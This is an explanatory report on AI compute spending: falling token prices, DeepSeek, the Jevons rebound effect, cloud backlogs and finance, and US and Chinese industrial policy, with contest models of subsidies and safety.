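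Some of the fall in prices came from competition rather than efficiency. Appenzeller lists six causes, five of them technical: better chips, less precise arithmetic, better software, smaller models that perform as well as larger ones did, and better training methods. The sixth is competition from open models, which forced sellers to accept lower profit margins. Lower margins save customers money but don't reduce the number of chips or the electricity needed to serve them.

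A lower price per token also does not always mean a lower price per task. Models that reason at length before answering use many more tokens than older models. If the price per token falls tenfold and a task takes 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much, though the customer may get a much better answer.

### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025 investors briefly bet that efficiency gains would reduce spending on chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published its V3 model in late December, and on 20 January it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model and cost far less to use. DeepSeek's technical report for V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, which newspapers rounded to $6 million and often compared with the billions that American companies were spending.

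DeepSeek calculated the figure of about $5.6 million by multiplying the 2.788 million hours of chip time used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with US export controls. With that many chips, the training would take a little under two months.

V3 needed so little chip time partly because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of what the largest open models of 2024 required.

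The $6 million covered only one successful training run. DeepSeek said in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries and the price of the chips, which would have been tens of millions of dollars for the 2,048 used in that run. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. DeepSeek later said that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000. It therefore makes little sense to compare the $6 million with an American company's yearly capital spending, which pays for data centres that train many models and serve customers for years.

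Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that V3 was roughly on trend. He guessed that training costs for a given capability were falling about fourfold a year, and wrote that Anthropic had trained a stronger model nine to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But his guess is close to the independent estimates of 3.9-fold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $25 million to train would cost about $6 million a year later.

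On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which took almost $600 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Investors reasoned that if developers could build good models with fewer chips, Nvidia would sell fewer chips.

The largest buyers kept to their spending plans or exceeded them. Four days after R1's release, Meta announced that it would spend $60–65 billion in 2025, and it spent $72 billion. Alphabet announced $75 billion in early February and spent $91 billion. Amazon announced about $100 billion the same week and spent $128 billion. Microsoft kept to its plan of $80 billion for the financial year. By July 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

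These figures rule out the prediction that one large efficiency gain would soon reduce spending, but they don't show that DeepSeek caused the increase. The companies had been planning new data centres for months or years, and nobody knows what they would have spent if DeepSeek had not released R1. Litowitz and colleagues write that DeepSeek's low prices set off "an explosion of demand", because cheaper tokens made uses such as bulk document processing affordable. Their explanation is plausible, but they don't measure the effect of lower prices separately from everything else that was increasing demand in 2025.

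### The rebound effect

During the DeepSeek sell-off, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote on social media that the "Jevons paradox" had struck again. The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. The engines needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power worth using in industries that had never used it before.

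Whether that happens depends on how strongly people respond to a lower price. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, e. If e is 1.5, a 1 percent fall in price leads people to buy about 1.5 percent more. When e stays constant, the amount people buy (Q) and the amount they spend (S) depend on the price (P) as follows:

Q = A × P^(−e)

S = P × Q = A × P^(1−e)

A stands for everything else that affects demand, such as how good the product is and how many people know about it. If the price halves and A stays the same, spending changes by a factor of 2^(e−1).

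| Elasticity (e) | Use when the price halves | Spending when the price halves | Spending when the price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 1 |
| 1.1 | × 2.14 | × 1.07 | × 1.26 |
| 1.5 | × 2.83 | × 1.41 | × 3.16 |

Every row shows a rebound effect, because people use more when the price falls, but total spending rises only when e is greater than 1. The same condition applies to chips. If an efficiency gain halves the compute needed for each task and sellers pass on the whole saving, total compute use also changes by a factor of 2^(e−1). When e is greater than 1, total compute use rises despite the efficiency gain, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

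The few available estimates of e for AI are close to 1 or below it. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales data from Microsoft's cloud and from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. They estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1 and concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox. OpenRouter's own *State of AI* (2025), written with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared models at different prices and found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. But that comparison is a poor guide to e because the more expensive models were usually better, and many customers chose them for their quality, which hides the effect of price.

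If e is only slightly above 1, lower prices explain little of the growth in spending. Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies use AI models, gives a rough illustration. Amazon reports that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens as a year earlier and that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. If both figures applied to the same customers, the average price per token fell by about 59 percent. With e = 1.1, that fall would have multiplied use by 2.7 but spending by only 1.09. The remaining 6.4-fold increase in spending would have to come from A, which includes better models, new customers and work that companies moved from other services. Amazon was adding new models during this period, including several from OpenAI.

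The calculation mixes two groups of customers, so its exact numbers mean little. The short-run estimate may also be too low for the longer run, since companies need time to redesign their work around a cheaper service. Even so, lower prices alone would be unlikely to produce a sevenfold rise in spending, because with a 59 percent price fall, e would have to be about 3.2.

In an earlier case, efficiency gains in data centres almost offset the growth in demand. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) reports that data centres' computation grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 percent, which implies that the electricity needed per unit of computation fell about sixfold. Demand also grew for other reasons, including smartphones and online video, so efficiency alone increased demand by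 less than the totals suggest.

Wiesner and colleagues argue that demand for AI models that reason will not level off as it did for earlier digital services, which were limited by the time people have to watch videos or search the web. A reasoning model can always use more compute to consider more possible solutions, check its work or train itself further. They predict that even a tenfold gain in hardware efficiency and a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would go into deeper reasoning and wider use. Their argument shows that models can use more compute, but not that customers will pay for it.

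### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two simultaneous effects of efficiency gains. More companies can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and each company can train a better model with the money it already has (the performance effect).

Suppose a leader can spend $10 billion on training, a follower can spend $100 million, and a certain capability costs $1 billion. Only the leader can afford it. After a tenfold efficiency gain, the capability costs $100 million, so the follower can afford it too. But the leader's $10 billion now buys what $100 billion would have bought before. The leader can still train with 100 times as much compute as the follower, and may reach capabilities that nobody has had before. Pilz and colleagues conclude that companies with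 the most compute will tend to discover new capabilities first, even as older capabilities spread.

This gives the leader a reason to keep spending. Once a follower can offer last year's best model at a low price, the leader can no longer charge a premium for that model. To keep earning one, it needs a model the follower cannot yet match. The access effect shortens the time in which the leader can profit from each model, and the performance effect makes the next model cheaper to develop.

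Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle increased their combined share of the world's compute from 63 percent in early 2024 to about 71 percent at the end of 2025. There is also some evidence that efficiency gains help the largest companies more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the measured progress in algorithms came from changes that save more compute in larger models, so small models had gained much less.

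The performance effect weakens where better performance stops being useful. If both the leader's and the follower's models can transcribe medical notes without mistakes, the leader's extra compute gives it no advantage in that market. The extra compute still helps in work such as drug research or software security, where a better result can be worth a great deal. How long spending keeps rising therefore depends partly on how much of the demand for AI comes from each kind of work.

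In October 2026, Meta told investors that its personal agent, Muse, used a lot of compute but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. At the same time, it raised the low end of its planned capital spending range for 2026 from $130 billion to $135 billion.

The forecast covers only the cost of running Muse. If it is correct, Muse will need fewer chips a year from now unless people use it more than ten times as much. Meta said the lower cost would make Muse profitable once its revenue had grown. The company also needs chips for training. It released Muse Wonder, which Gerut calls its first frontier model, that same month, and a successor will take more compute to train if the industry's trend continues.

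### Could demand, finance or power end the rise?

For now, cloud companies report more demand than they can meet. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent in a year, and revenue at Amazon's AWS rose 39 percent. Customers have also signed contracts for years ahead. Microsoft reported a backlog of $677 billion in contracted business, up 73 percent (*FY27 Q1*), and 鲍 reports a backlog of $578 billion at AWS.

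These backlogs are weaker evidence of lasting demand than they appear, because a few AI developers account for much of the total. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI made up about 45 percent of its $625 billion backlog. OpenAI was losing money and relied on investors to pay its bills. If its customers stopped increasing their use, or its investors stopped funding it, a large part of the contracted demand could disappear at once.

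Finance is already getting tighter. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page included a forecast that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all had negative free cash flow that quarter. Alphabet's capital spending was 121 percent of its operating cash flow (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*), and it raised money by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt. Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine and built up an inventory of the AI chips it sells, so AI was not the only cause of its negative free cash flow.

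Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent after its October results, losing $500 billion in value, and Amazon's fell about 7 percent. Both companies had missed analysts' revenue forecasts. Microsoft and Meta beat theirs and their shares rose, so investors have not simply turned against AI spending. Alphabet's results were weak in search advertising, which has long paid for its other projects. Search revenue grew 12 percent, down from 19 percent at the start of the year, and some investors fear that AI is taking business from it. If so, AI could shrink one of the main sources of money for further AI development.

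A shortage of finance would take time to reduce spending, because companies have made commitments years ahead. Alphabet's commitments total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. That is about two years of its revenue. Of the total, $924 billion is for purchases such as equipment and energy, and most of the rest is for leases that have not started. Spending in 2027 will therefore partly reflect what companies believed in 2025 and 2026. Companies also need to replace equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete, even if they want no more compute than they have. Servers and networking gear make up about 65 percent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure, and it expects them to last six years.

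Electricity is a small part of the cost but could still limit growth. Litowitz and colleagues cite projections that AI will use between 165 and 326 terawatt-hours a year in the United States by 2028, up from 53–76 in 2024. The upper figure is about 7 percent of the country's expected generation. That much electricity would cost roughly $23 billion a year at industrial prices, a little over a tenth of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Companies can easily afford that, so the price is unlikely to stop them. Getting enough electricity to data centres is harder, because power plants and transmission lines can take longer to build than the data centres themselves.

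Litowitz and colleagues judge that the number of installed chips, rather than energy, was the limit in 2024. In 2026, construction held back at least one company. Microsoft had customers waiting but cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late.

If power becomes the main limit, efficiency gains will become more valuable. A company that cannot get more electricity can still run more AI by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. A power shortage could therefore slow the construction of data centres while companies kept buying chips.

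## What do the US and Chinese governments do to build up their AI industries?

The US government subsidises chip factories, speeds up permits for data centres and buys AI for its armed forces, but private companies pay for most of the build-up. China's government invests more directly, through state funds, subsidised computing and cheap power, and it pushes harder to get AI into everyday use. The two governments' budgets are hard to compare because many of the sums they announce are requests that a legislature may reject or private investment that officials hope to attract.

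### American support for chip factories

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $52.7 billion for the American chip industry, including $39 billion to help companies build and expand factories. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants for its factories in Arizona. Chipmakers also get a tax credit for part of what they invest. Congress set it at 25 percent in 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in July 2025, so a company that spends $20 billion on a qualifying factory gets $7 billion back. The credit has no cap, so its final cost depends on how much companies build.

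The Trump administration has turned some of the grants into shares. In August 2025 it agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel, the largest American chipmaker with its own factories, for $8.9 billion (433.3 million shares at $20.47 each). The money came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that the government had promised Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. Intel therefore got no more public money than it was already due, although taxpayers now had shares that could rise in value.

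### Permits, land and tax breaks for data centres

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which recommended more than 90 measures to help American companies build and sell AI. The plan had no budget of its own. The same day, Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to speed up environmental reviews for data centres needing more than 100 megawatts of new power, and to make federal land available for them. That week the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, where private developers could build data centres and power plants.

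Faster permits cost the government little and can be worth a lot to a company with customers waiting. But federal officials control only part of the process, because states and utilities make many of the decisions about connecting a data centre to the grid. Kyle Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the United States also needed more transformers and transmission equipment.

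A second order created a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips to models and applications. Approved packages can get government loans, loan guarantees and insurance against political risk. The aim is to have other countries build on American technology instead of Chinese. Most of this support is credit, so if borrowers repay, it costs taxpayers much less than the amount lent.

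The largest sum announced at the White House was private money. In January 2025 Trump appeared with the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to present Stargate, a plan for the companies and their investors to put $500 billion into American data centres over four years. Trump offered help with permits and electricity. In March TSMC's chief executive joined him to announce that the company would invest another $100 billion of its own money in Arizona. Counting either sum as industrial policy would greatly overstate the US government's investment in AI.

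A general tax break may be worth more to US data centre owners than any AI-specific programme. The July 2025 tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of servers and other equipment in the year they buy them. At a tax rate of 21 percent and an interest rate of 8 percent, deducting the cost immediately instead of over the usual six tax years saves about 2.6 percent of the purchase price. If companies bought $400 billion of equipment in a year, they would save roughly $10 billion.

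### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to apply AI to scientific research. It gives scientists access to federal data, supercomputers and AI tools for problems such as childhood cancer, power grid planning and the design of nuclear weapon components. In July 2026 officials announced more than $5 billion in federal commitments and contributions from more than 15 agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

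Most of that money appears to come from the Energy Department, whose 278 awards total up to $5 billion. Skinner (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of the projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. Companies and other partners have promised another $800 million, according to the Department of Energy (2026), but this includes computing credits and access to models as well as cash.

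It is unclear how much of the public money is new. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, found that most of the first $614 million in awards and funding calls came from the Energy Department's regular budget, including money for work it was already funding. The American Institute of Physics quotes a Democratic member of Congress who supports the mission but points out that the administration had also proposed cutting the department's Office of Science by 7 percent.

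The US government's own compute is small by commercial standards. *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026) estimates that the Energy Department's supercomputers use about 230 megawatts of power, roughly a fifth of the capacity of one data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. The department relies on industry for new machines, and its *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) lists one partnership with the chipmaker AMD and two with Oracle and Nvidia.

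### Military budgets

The Pentagon wants to spend far more. In April 2026 it asked Congress for $46.0 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The money would pay for government-owned data centres, regional computing centres near military commands and container-sized computers for use in the field. FedScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion for a new AI Arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion plan for supercomputers and secure data centres that seems to be part of the same request.

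The Department of War asked for another $2.4 billion for classified AI projects, $500 million for AI in areas such as intelligence reporting and maintenance, and $53.6 billion for drones. Much of the drone money would go to aircraft, logistics and defences against enemy drones. Only $4.5 billion is specifically for the software and controls that let drones work together.

Most of the drone money was for one office, the Defense Autonomous Working Group. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the office's budget would have grown from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a year, with only $1 billion of that in the regular defence budget. The rest of the drone money and the $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure were part of a separate $350 billion request. The administration needed Congress to approve that request through reconciliation,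 which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority.

That bill is unlikely to pass in anything like its original form. Senators who write the defence budget were already doubtful in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that without the bill he would consider giving up some expensive traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

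Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the request into their regular defence bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* highlights munitions, missile defence and fighter aircraft, and adds $3 billion for the drone group. If Congress approved all $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, which MeriTalk describes as a multi-year effort, the total would only match Microsoft's capital spending from July to September 2026.

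The Pentagon is also becoming a lender and investor. It asked for $20 billion to support loans to companies that make critical technologies. Under US budget rules, an agency must set aside only what it expects to lose on a loan, so an appropriation can support a much larger amount of lending, and Congress has already authorised up to $200 billion. The largest item in the industrial part of the request was $48.7 billion for critical minerals, more than for AI infrastructure. This reflects how heavily American manufacturers depend on China for these minerals.

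### China's plans and state funds

China's State Council, its cabinet, set out the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. The policy calls for AI throughout science, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The State Council wants adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The document does not define how officials will measure adoption, and it sets no overall budget. Ministries and local governments are supposed to turn the policy into their own programmes.

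AI Plus is also part of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. Chan notes that the plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign technology controls, especially in semiconductors, and makes robotics a priority.

Much of the money comes from funds that buy shares in companies. China's national chip fund, often called the Big Fund, has raised money three times, and the third round was slightly larger than the first two combined.

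| Fund | Set up | Size | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, first round | 2014 | 139 billion yuan (about $22 billion) | Chip factories |
| National chip fund, second round | 2019 | 204 billion yuan (about $29 billion) | Chip factories, equipment and materials |
| National chip fund, third round | 2024 | 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) | The chip supply chain |
| National AI industry fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | AI companies |
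| National venture capital guidance fund | 2025 | Target of nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) | Start-ups in robotics, AI and other new technologies |

These amounts cannot simply be added up. The third chip fund invests in the AI industry fund, so adding the two would count some money twice. State banks supplied about a third of the chip fund's capital. The venture fund's target covers 20 years and includes money that officials hope to raise from local governments and private investors, which makes it more like Stargate than a government budget.

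China's first chip fund also came before the American restrictions on AI chips. Chan traces the current policy to 2014, when China announced that it wanted to lead in every major part of the semiconductor industry by 2030. He adds that US controls later made self-sufficiency much more urgent.

### Subsidised compute and cheap power

Chinese cities subsidise AI companies' computing bills with vouchers. Shenzhen offers up to 500 million yuan (about $70 million) a year in vouchers to companies that rent compute to train models. A voucher covers up to half the rental contract, or 60 percent for a start-up, with a limit of 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) per company. That can halve the cost of a small training run, but the limit is too low to help much with training a frontier model.

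In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. These chips generally need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. If they need 40 percent more and electricity is half price, the operator's electricity bill is still 30 percent lower than with Nvidia chips at the full rate. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, though, so the discount cannot make up for a chip that is much slower or hard to program. Officials have also told data centres that receive state money to use domestic chips, according to Reuters.

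China can also build power plants quickly. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind, according to Chan. In four years it built as much capacity as the entire US power system has. Solar farms produce well below their maximum output on average, so these figures overstate the extra electricity. Still, few Chinese data centres should have to wait years for power.

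Chinese local governments have wasted some of the money. In March 2025 *MIT Technology Review* cited Chinese reports that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing resources were idle. Many local governments had rushed to build data centres with little experience of what AI companies needed, and some sites were too remote or badly equipped to attract customers. Figures for installed compute can therefore overstate the useful capacity a subsidy has created.

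### Is China trying to build general AI?

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that will make factories, hospitals and government offices more productive, and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He describes China as running several races at once, in efficient models, adoption and AI for the physical world. Robotics suits China's strengths in manufacturing, batteries and sensors. Unitree, a Chinese company, said it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

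The leading Chinese labs describe their goals differently, as Chan acknowledges. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told a Chinese outlet in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. In February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective, and that September he described AGI as a step towards artificial superintelligence.

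Government statements are less clear than Chan suggests. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. A month later, the city of Beijing published measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would fit Chan's account.

China's state spending is better evidence for Chan's view than its official wording. Its known programmes spread money across chips, robots and thousands of companies, and none gives a single lab anything like the budget of an American frontier developer. But a shortage of chips would also push China towards efficiency and adoption, and Chan himself names limited compute and capital as causes. The government's choices while chips are scarce are therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it had plenty. If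 Chinese labs want AGI and could buy enough compute, they might pursue it without orders from Beijing.

How much the United States would need to spend in a contest depends partly on how much winning is worth to China. Suppose winning is worth $400 billion to the United States and the two countries are equally efficient. In the contest model, each spends $100 billion if winning is worth just as much to China. If it is worth only $100 billion to China, the United States spends $64 billion and China $16 billion. An American government that wrongly assumed China valued winning equally would overspend.

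### What a subsidy does in a race

A government has a reason to subsidise a company in a race if winning is worth more to the country than to the company. Suppose each country has one company, for which winning is worth $400 billion. Winning is worth $800 billion to the country as a whole, because it also brings security and tax revenue. Each government can pay half the cost of its company's compute. The contest model gives these results:

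| Who subsidises | Total spent on compute, public and private | Country 1's chance of winning | Country 1's expected net gain | Country 2's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $200 billion | 50% | $300 billion | $300 billion |
| Only country 1 | $267 billion | 67% | $356 billion | $178 billion |
| Both | $400 billion | 50% | $200 billion | $200 billion |

Each country does better with a subsidy whatever the other does, so both subsidise. Total spending doubles and the odds go back to even. Each country ends up $100 billion worse off than if neither had subsidised.

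Subsidies don't make the companies spend more of their own money. Each spends $100 billion when neither government subsidises, $89 billion when only one does and $100 billion when both do, with the public money on top. If winning were worth no more to the country than to its company, subsidising would cut country 1's net gain from $100 billion to $89 billion. The case for a subsidy therefore depends on the extra national benefit, which nobody knows how to measure for AI.

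### How cheaper compute affects safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the risk of a disaster to the contest. Each player buys compute at a set price and divides it between performance and safety. More performance raises its chance of winning. In the basic version any player can cause a disaster, in which case nobody gets the prize and everybody pays a cost. Performance (p) and safety (s) depend on compute as follows:

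p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of compute the player uses for performance and safety. A and B measure how productive that compute is. The exponents β and α determine how quickly performance and safety improve with more compute. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Safety, s, is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 9 means nine to one, or a 90 percent chance.

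If two identical players both get cheaper compute, Jensen and colleagues find that the world becomes less safe when θ is greater than α/β and safer when θ is smaller. If a player doubles both kinds of compute, for example, safety work multiplies s by 2^α, but the gain in performance divides it by 2^(θβ).

If two players each start with a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, the chance that neither causes one is 81 percent. If both double their compute and α = β = 0.5, that chance rises to about 84 percent when θ = 0.5, stays at 81 percent when θ = 1 and falls to about 75 percent when θ = 2. The players would also divide their compute differently, which alters the numbers but not the direction of the change.

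The model does not include time, so it cannot show whether a subsidy makes AI arrive sooner. Performance is the closest substitute for speed. With β = 0.5, doubling the compute used for performance raises performance by about 41 percent. If there is no danger of a disaster, a lower price for everyone leaves spending unchanged, as in the standard contest model.

Jensen and colleagues also keep the number of players fixed. The ordinary contest model suggests that cutting the price of compute for everyone would not bring in new players, because a weaker company would be just as far behind on cost. A subsidy for that company alone could bring it in. But a price cut for everyone can still bring in a company that needs a minimum amount of compute to build a useful product, as in the access effect.

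A large enough subsidy for only one player makes the race safer. The favoured player gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend heavily on safety. As its price of compute approaches zero, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent. This result assumes that the favoured player has no reason to want more performance once it is sure to win, but a company that can sell better performance, or an army that can use it, does have a reason.

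A smaller subsidy can increase or reduce safety, depending on θ and on who gets it. Jensen and colleagues considered two players, one of which got twice as much performance from the same compute, and tried halving the price of compute for one or both. Subsidising only the more productive player was safest when θ was moderately high, and subsidising neither was safest when θ was higher still.

In many of the cases that Jensen and colleagues tested, it was safer to subsidise the less careful player than the more careful one. A subsidy for the more careful player, the one that thinks a disaster would be worse, can make the other cut corners to keep up. When the less careful player received the subsidy, it could relax and spend more on safety, and the more careful player did not cut its own safety work as much in response.

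These results come from computer tests of many combinations of numbers, without a general proof. They suggest that a government cannot count on the benefit of an overwhelming lead if its rival responds with subsidies too. When both governments subsidise compute, the result is closer to a general price cut, and its effect on safety depends on θ. Nobody has good estimates of θ for frontier AI models, so the model cannot be used to determine whether today's subsidies make AI more or less safe.

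### Other countries

Other governments are funding their own AI capacity, usually on a much smaller scale. In February 2025 the European Commission launched InvestAI, which aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. That total includes €20 billion for a few very large AI data centres. Japan announced in November 2024 that it would support chips and AI with more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) by 2030. South Korea's government proposed 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI in its 2026 budget, three times as much as the year before. India's national programme, worth about $1.25 billion over five years, rents AI chips to start-ups and researchers at subsidised prices.

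The Gulf states have money to invest and plenty of energy. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched an AI company, Humain, the same week. Both countries' spending makes them important sites for AI, but they are not independent suppliers of it because they depend on American chips, which need US export licences.

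Military spending could help more countries compete in AI. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, Katja Bego (2026) expects governments to treat AI increasingly as a security matter and AI power to spread among more countries. European Union members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier, and a growing share goes to new technology. Bego argues that defence contracts can give start-ups their first large customers and attract skilled workers, who later move into civilian AI. Silicon Valley began that way, and Israel and South Korea have built technology industries around their armed forces.

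The amounts are still modest. Bego reports that defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised $7.7 billion from venture capital funds between January and October 2025. That was more than double the total for 2024, but Meta alone spends $7.7 billion on capital projects in about three weeks. American investment in defence technology is roughly three times that of the European members of NATO. Defence money may be enough to build strong companies in drones or battlefield software, but probably not to train a frontier model. Bego expects smaller countries to do better at spreading and applying AI than at building the most advanced systems.

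She also thinks security policy could prolong the private spending boom. If investors lose confidence in AI companies, governments that regard those companies as strategic assets may feel pressure to help them with contracts or other support. Companies that expect such a rescue can take more risk now.

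## Is rivalry between states what drives the spending?

Rivalry between the United States and China probably directly explains only a small part of today's AI spending. Private companies pay for most of it, and the largest justify it to investors by citing customer demand. Their plans do not visibly follow Chinese progress. The rivalry has more influence indirectly, by shaping policies that make private investment cheaper or less risky.

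### Three explanations

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Either race could push spending up, but ordinary expected profit could also do so without a race.

If rivalry between states drives AI spending, the spending should follow the other country's progress and the alarm this causes in government. If rivalry between firms drives it, each company should respond to its competitors, most of which are in the same country. If expected profit drives it, the spending should follow customer demand and the return that lenders and shareholders require.

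Rival firms are also seeking profit, but their rivalry can lead them to make investments that leave all of them worse off. Suppose two companies each earn $20 billion a year from AI. If only one spends an extra $5 billion on a better model, it takes $8 billion in revenue from the other. If both spend the $5 billion, neither gains customers and each is $5 billion poorer. A company with no competitor would spend the $5 billion only if the better model brought in enough new business to justify the cost.

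| Event | Rivalry between states | Rivalry between firms | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| China releases a much better model | US spending rises | Rises if the model threatens to take customers | Depends on expected revenue |
| A US competitor spends more | Little change | Rises | Little change unless expected revenue changes |
| Customers want less AI | Little change | Falls slowly, because each company fears losing its place | Falls |
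| Capital becomes more expensive | Government money fills part of the gap | Falls, but companies protect their most competitive projects | Falls |
| US–China relations improve for good | Falls | Little change | Little change |

The most useful test would be a fall in demand, which has not happened yet. Financing tightened in 2026, but no large government programme made up the difference, and Alphabet sold shares and debt instead. Amazon and Google still expect to spend considerably more in 2027, which fits either rivalry between firms or confidence in future profits.

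### Who pays

Even on a generous count, the US government's share of the spending is below a tenth. If all of the roughly $5 billion for the Genesis Mission fell in 2026, and Congress approved the Pentagon's entire requests for that year of $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure and $2.9 billion for other AI projects, the public total would be $64 billion, including about $10 billion for the tax break on equipment. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720–740 billion. Without the Pentagon's requests, the public total falls to about $15 billion, or 2 percent of the companies' plans.

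This count leaves out support for chip factories, state and local tax breaks, and the AI services agencies already buy. But government use of AI also looks small beside commercial use. During the US campaign against Iran in early 2026, the Pentagon's Maven system processed about 20 billion tokens on its busiest day, according to Späth. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, which is only one marketplace, handled about 7.5 trillion tokens a week in January 2026. Maven's wartime peak was less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's daily average.

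The public share of spending is harder to estimate for China, where state-owned telecoms companies and local governments build data centres. Rivalry between states could therefore explain more of China's spending than of America's. But Chinese companies have not matched the American increase. ByteDance planned to spend only slightly more in 2026 than in 2025, while Amazon planned to spend 72 percent more. ByteDance may have wanted to spend more but been unable to buy the chips.

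### What companies tell investors and legislators

The largest companies explain their spending to investors mostly by pointing to unmet customer demand and signed contracts. Palantir is an exception, but it sells software to armed forces, so international rivalry is a source of demand for its products. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, told investors in early 2025 that the company was devoting itself "to the service of the West", according to the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of large technology companies.

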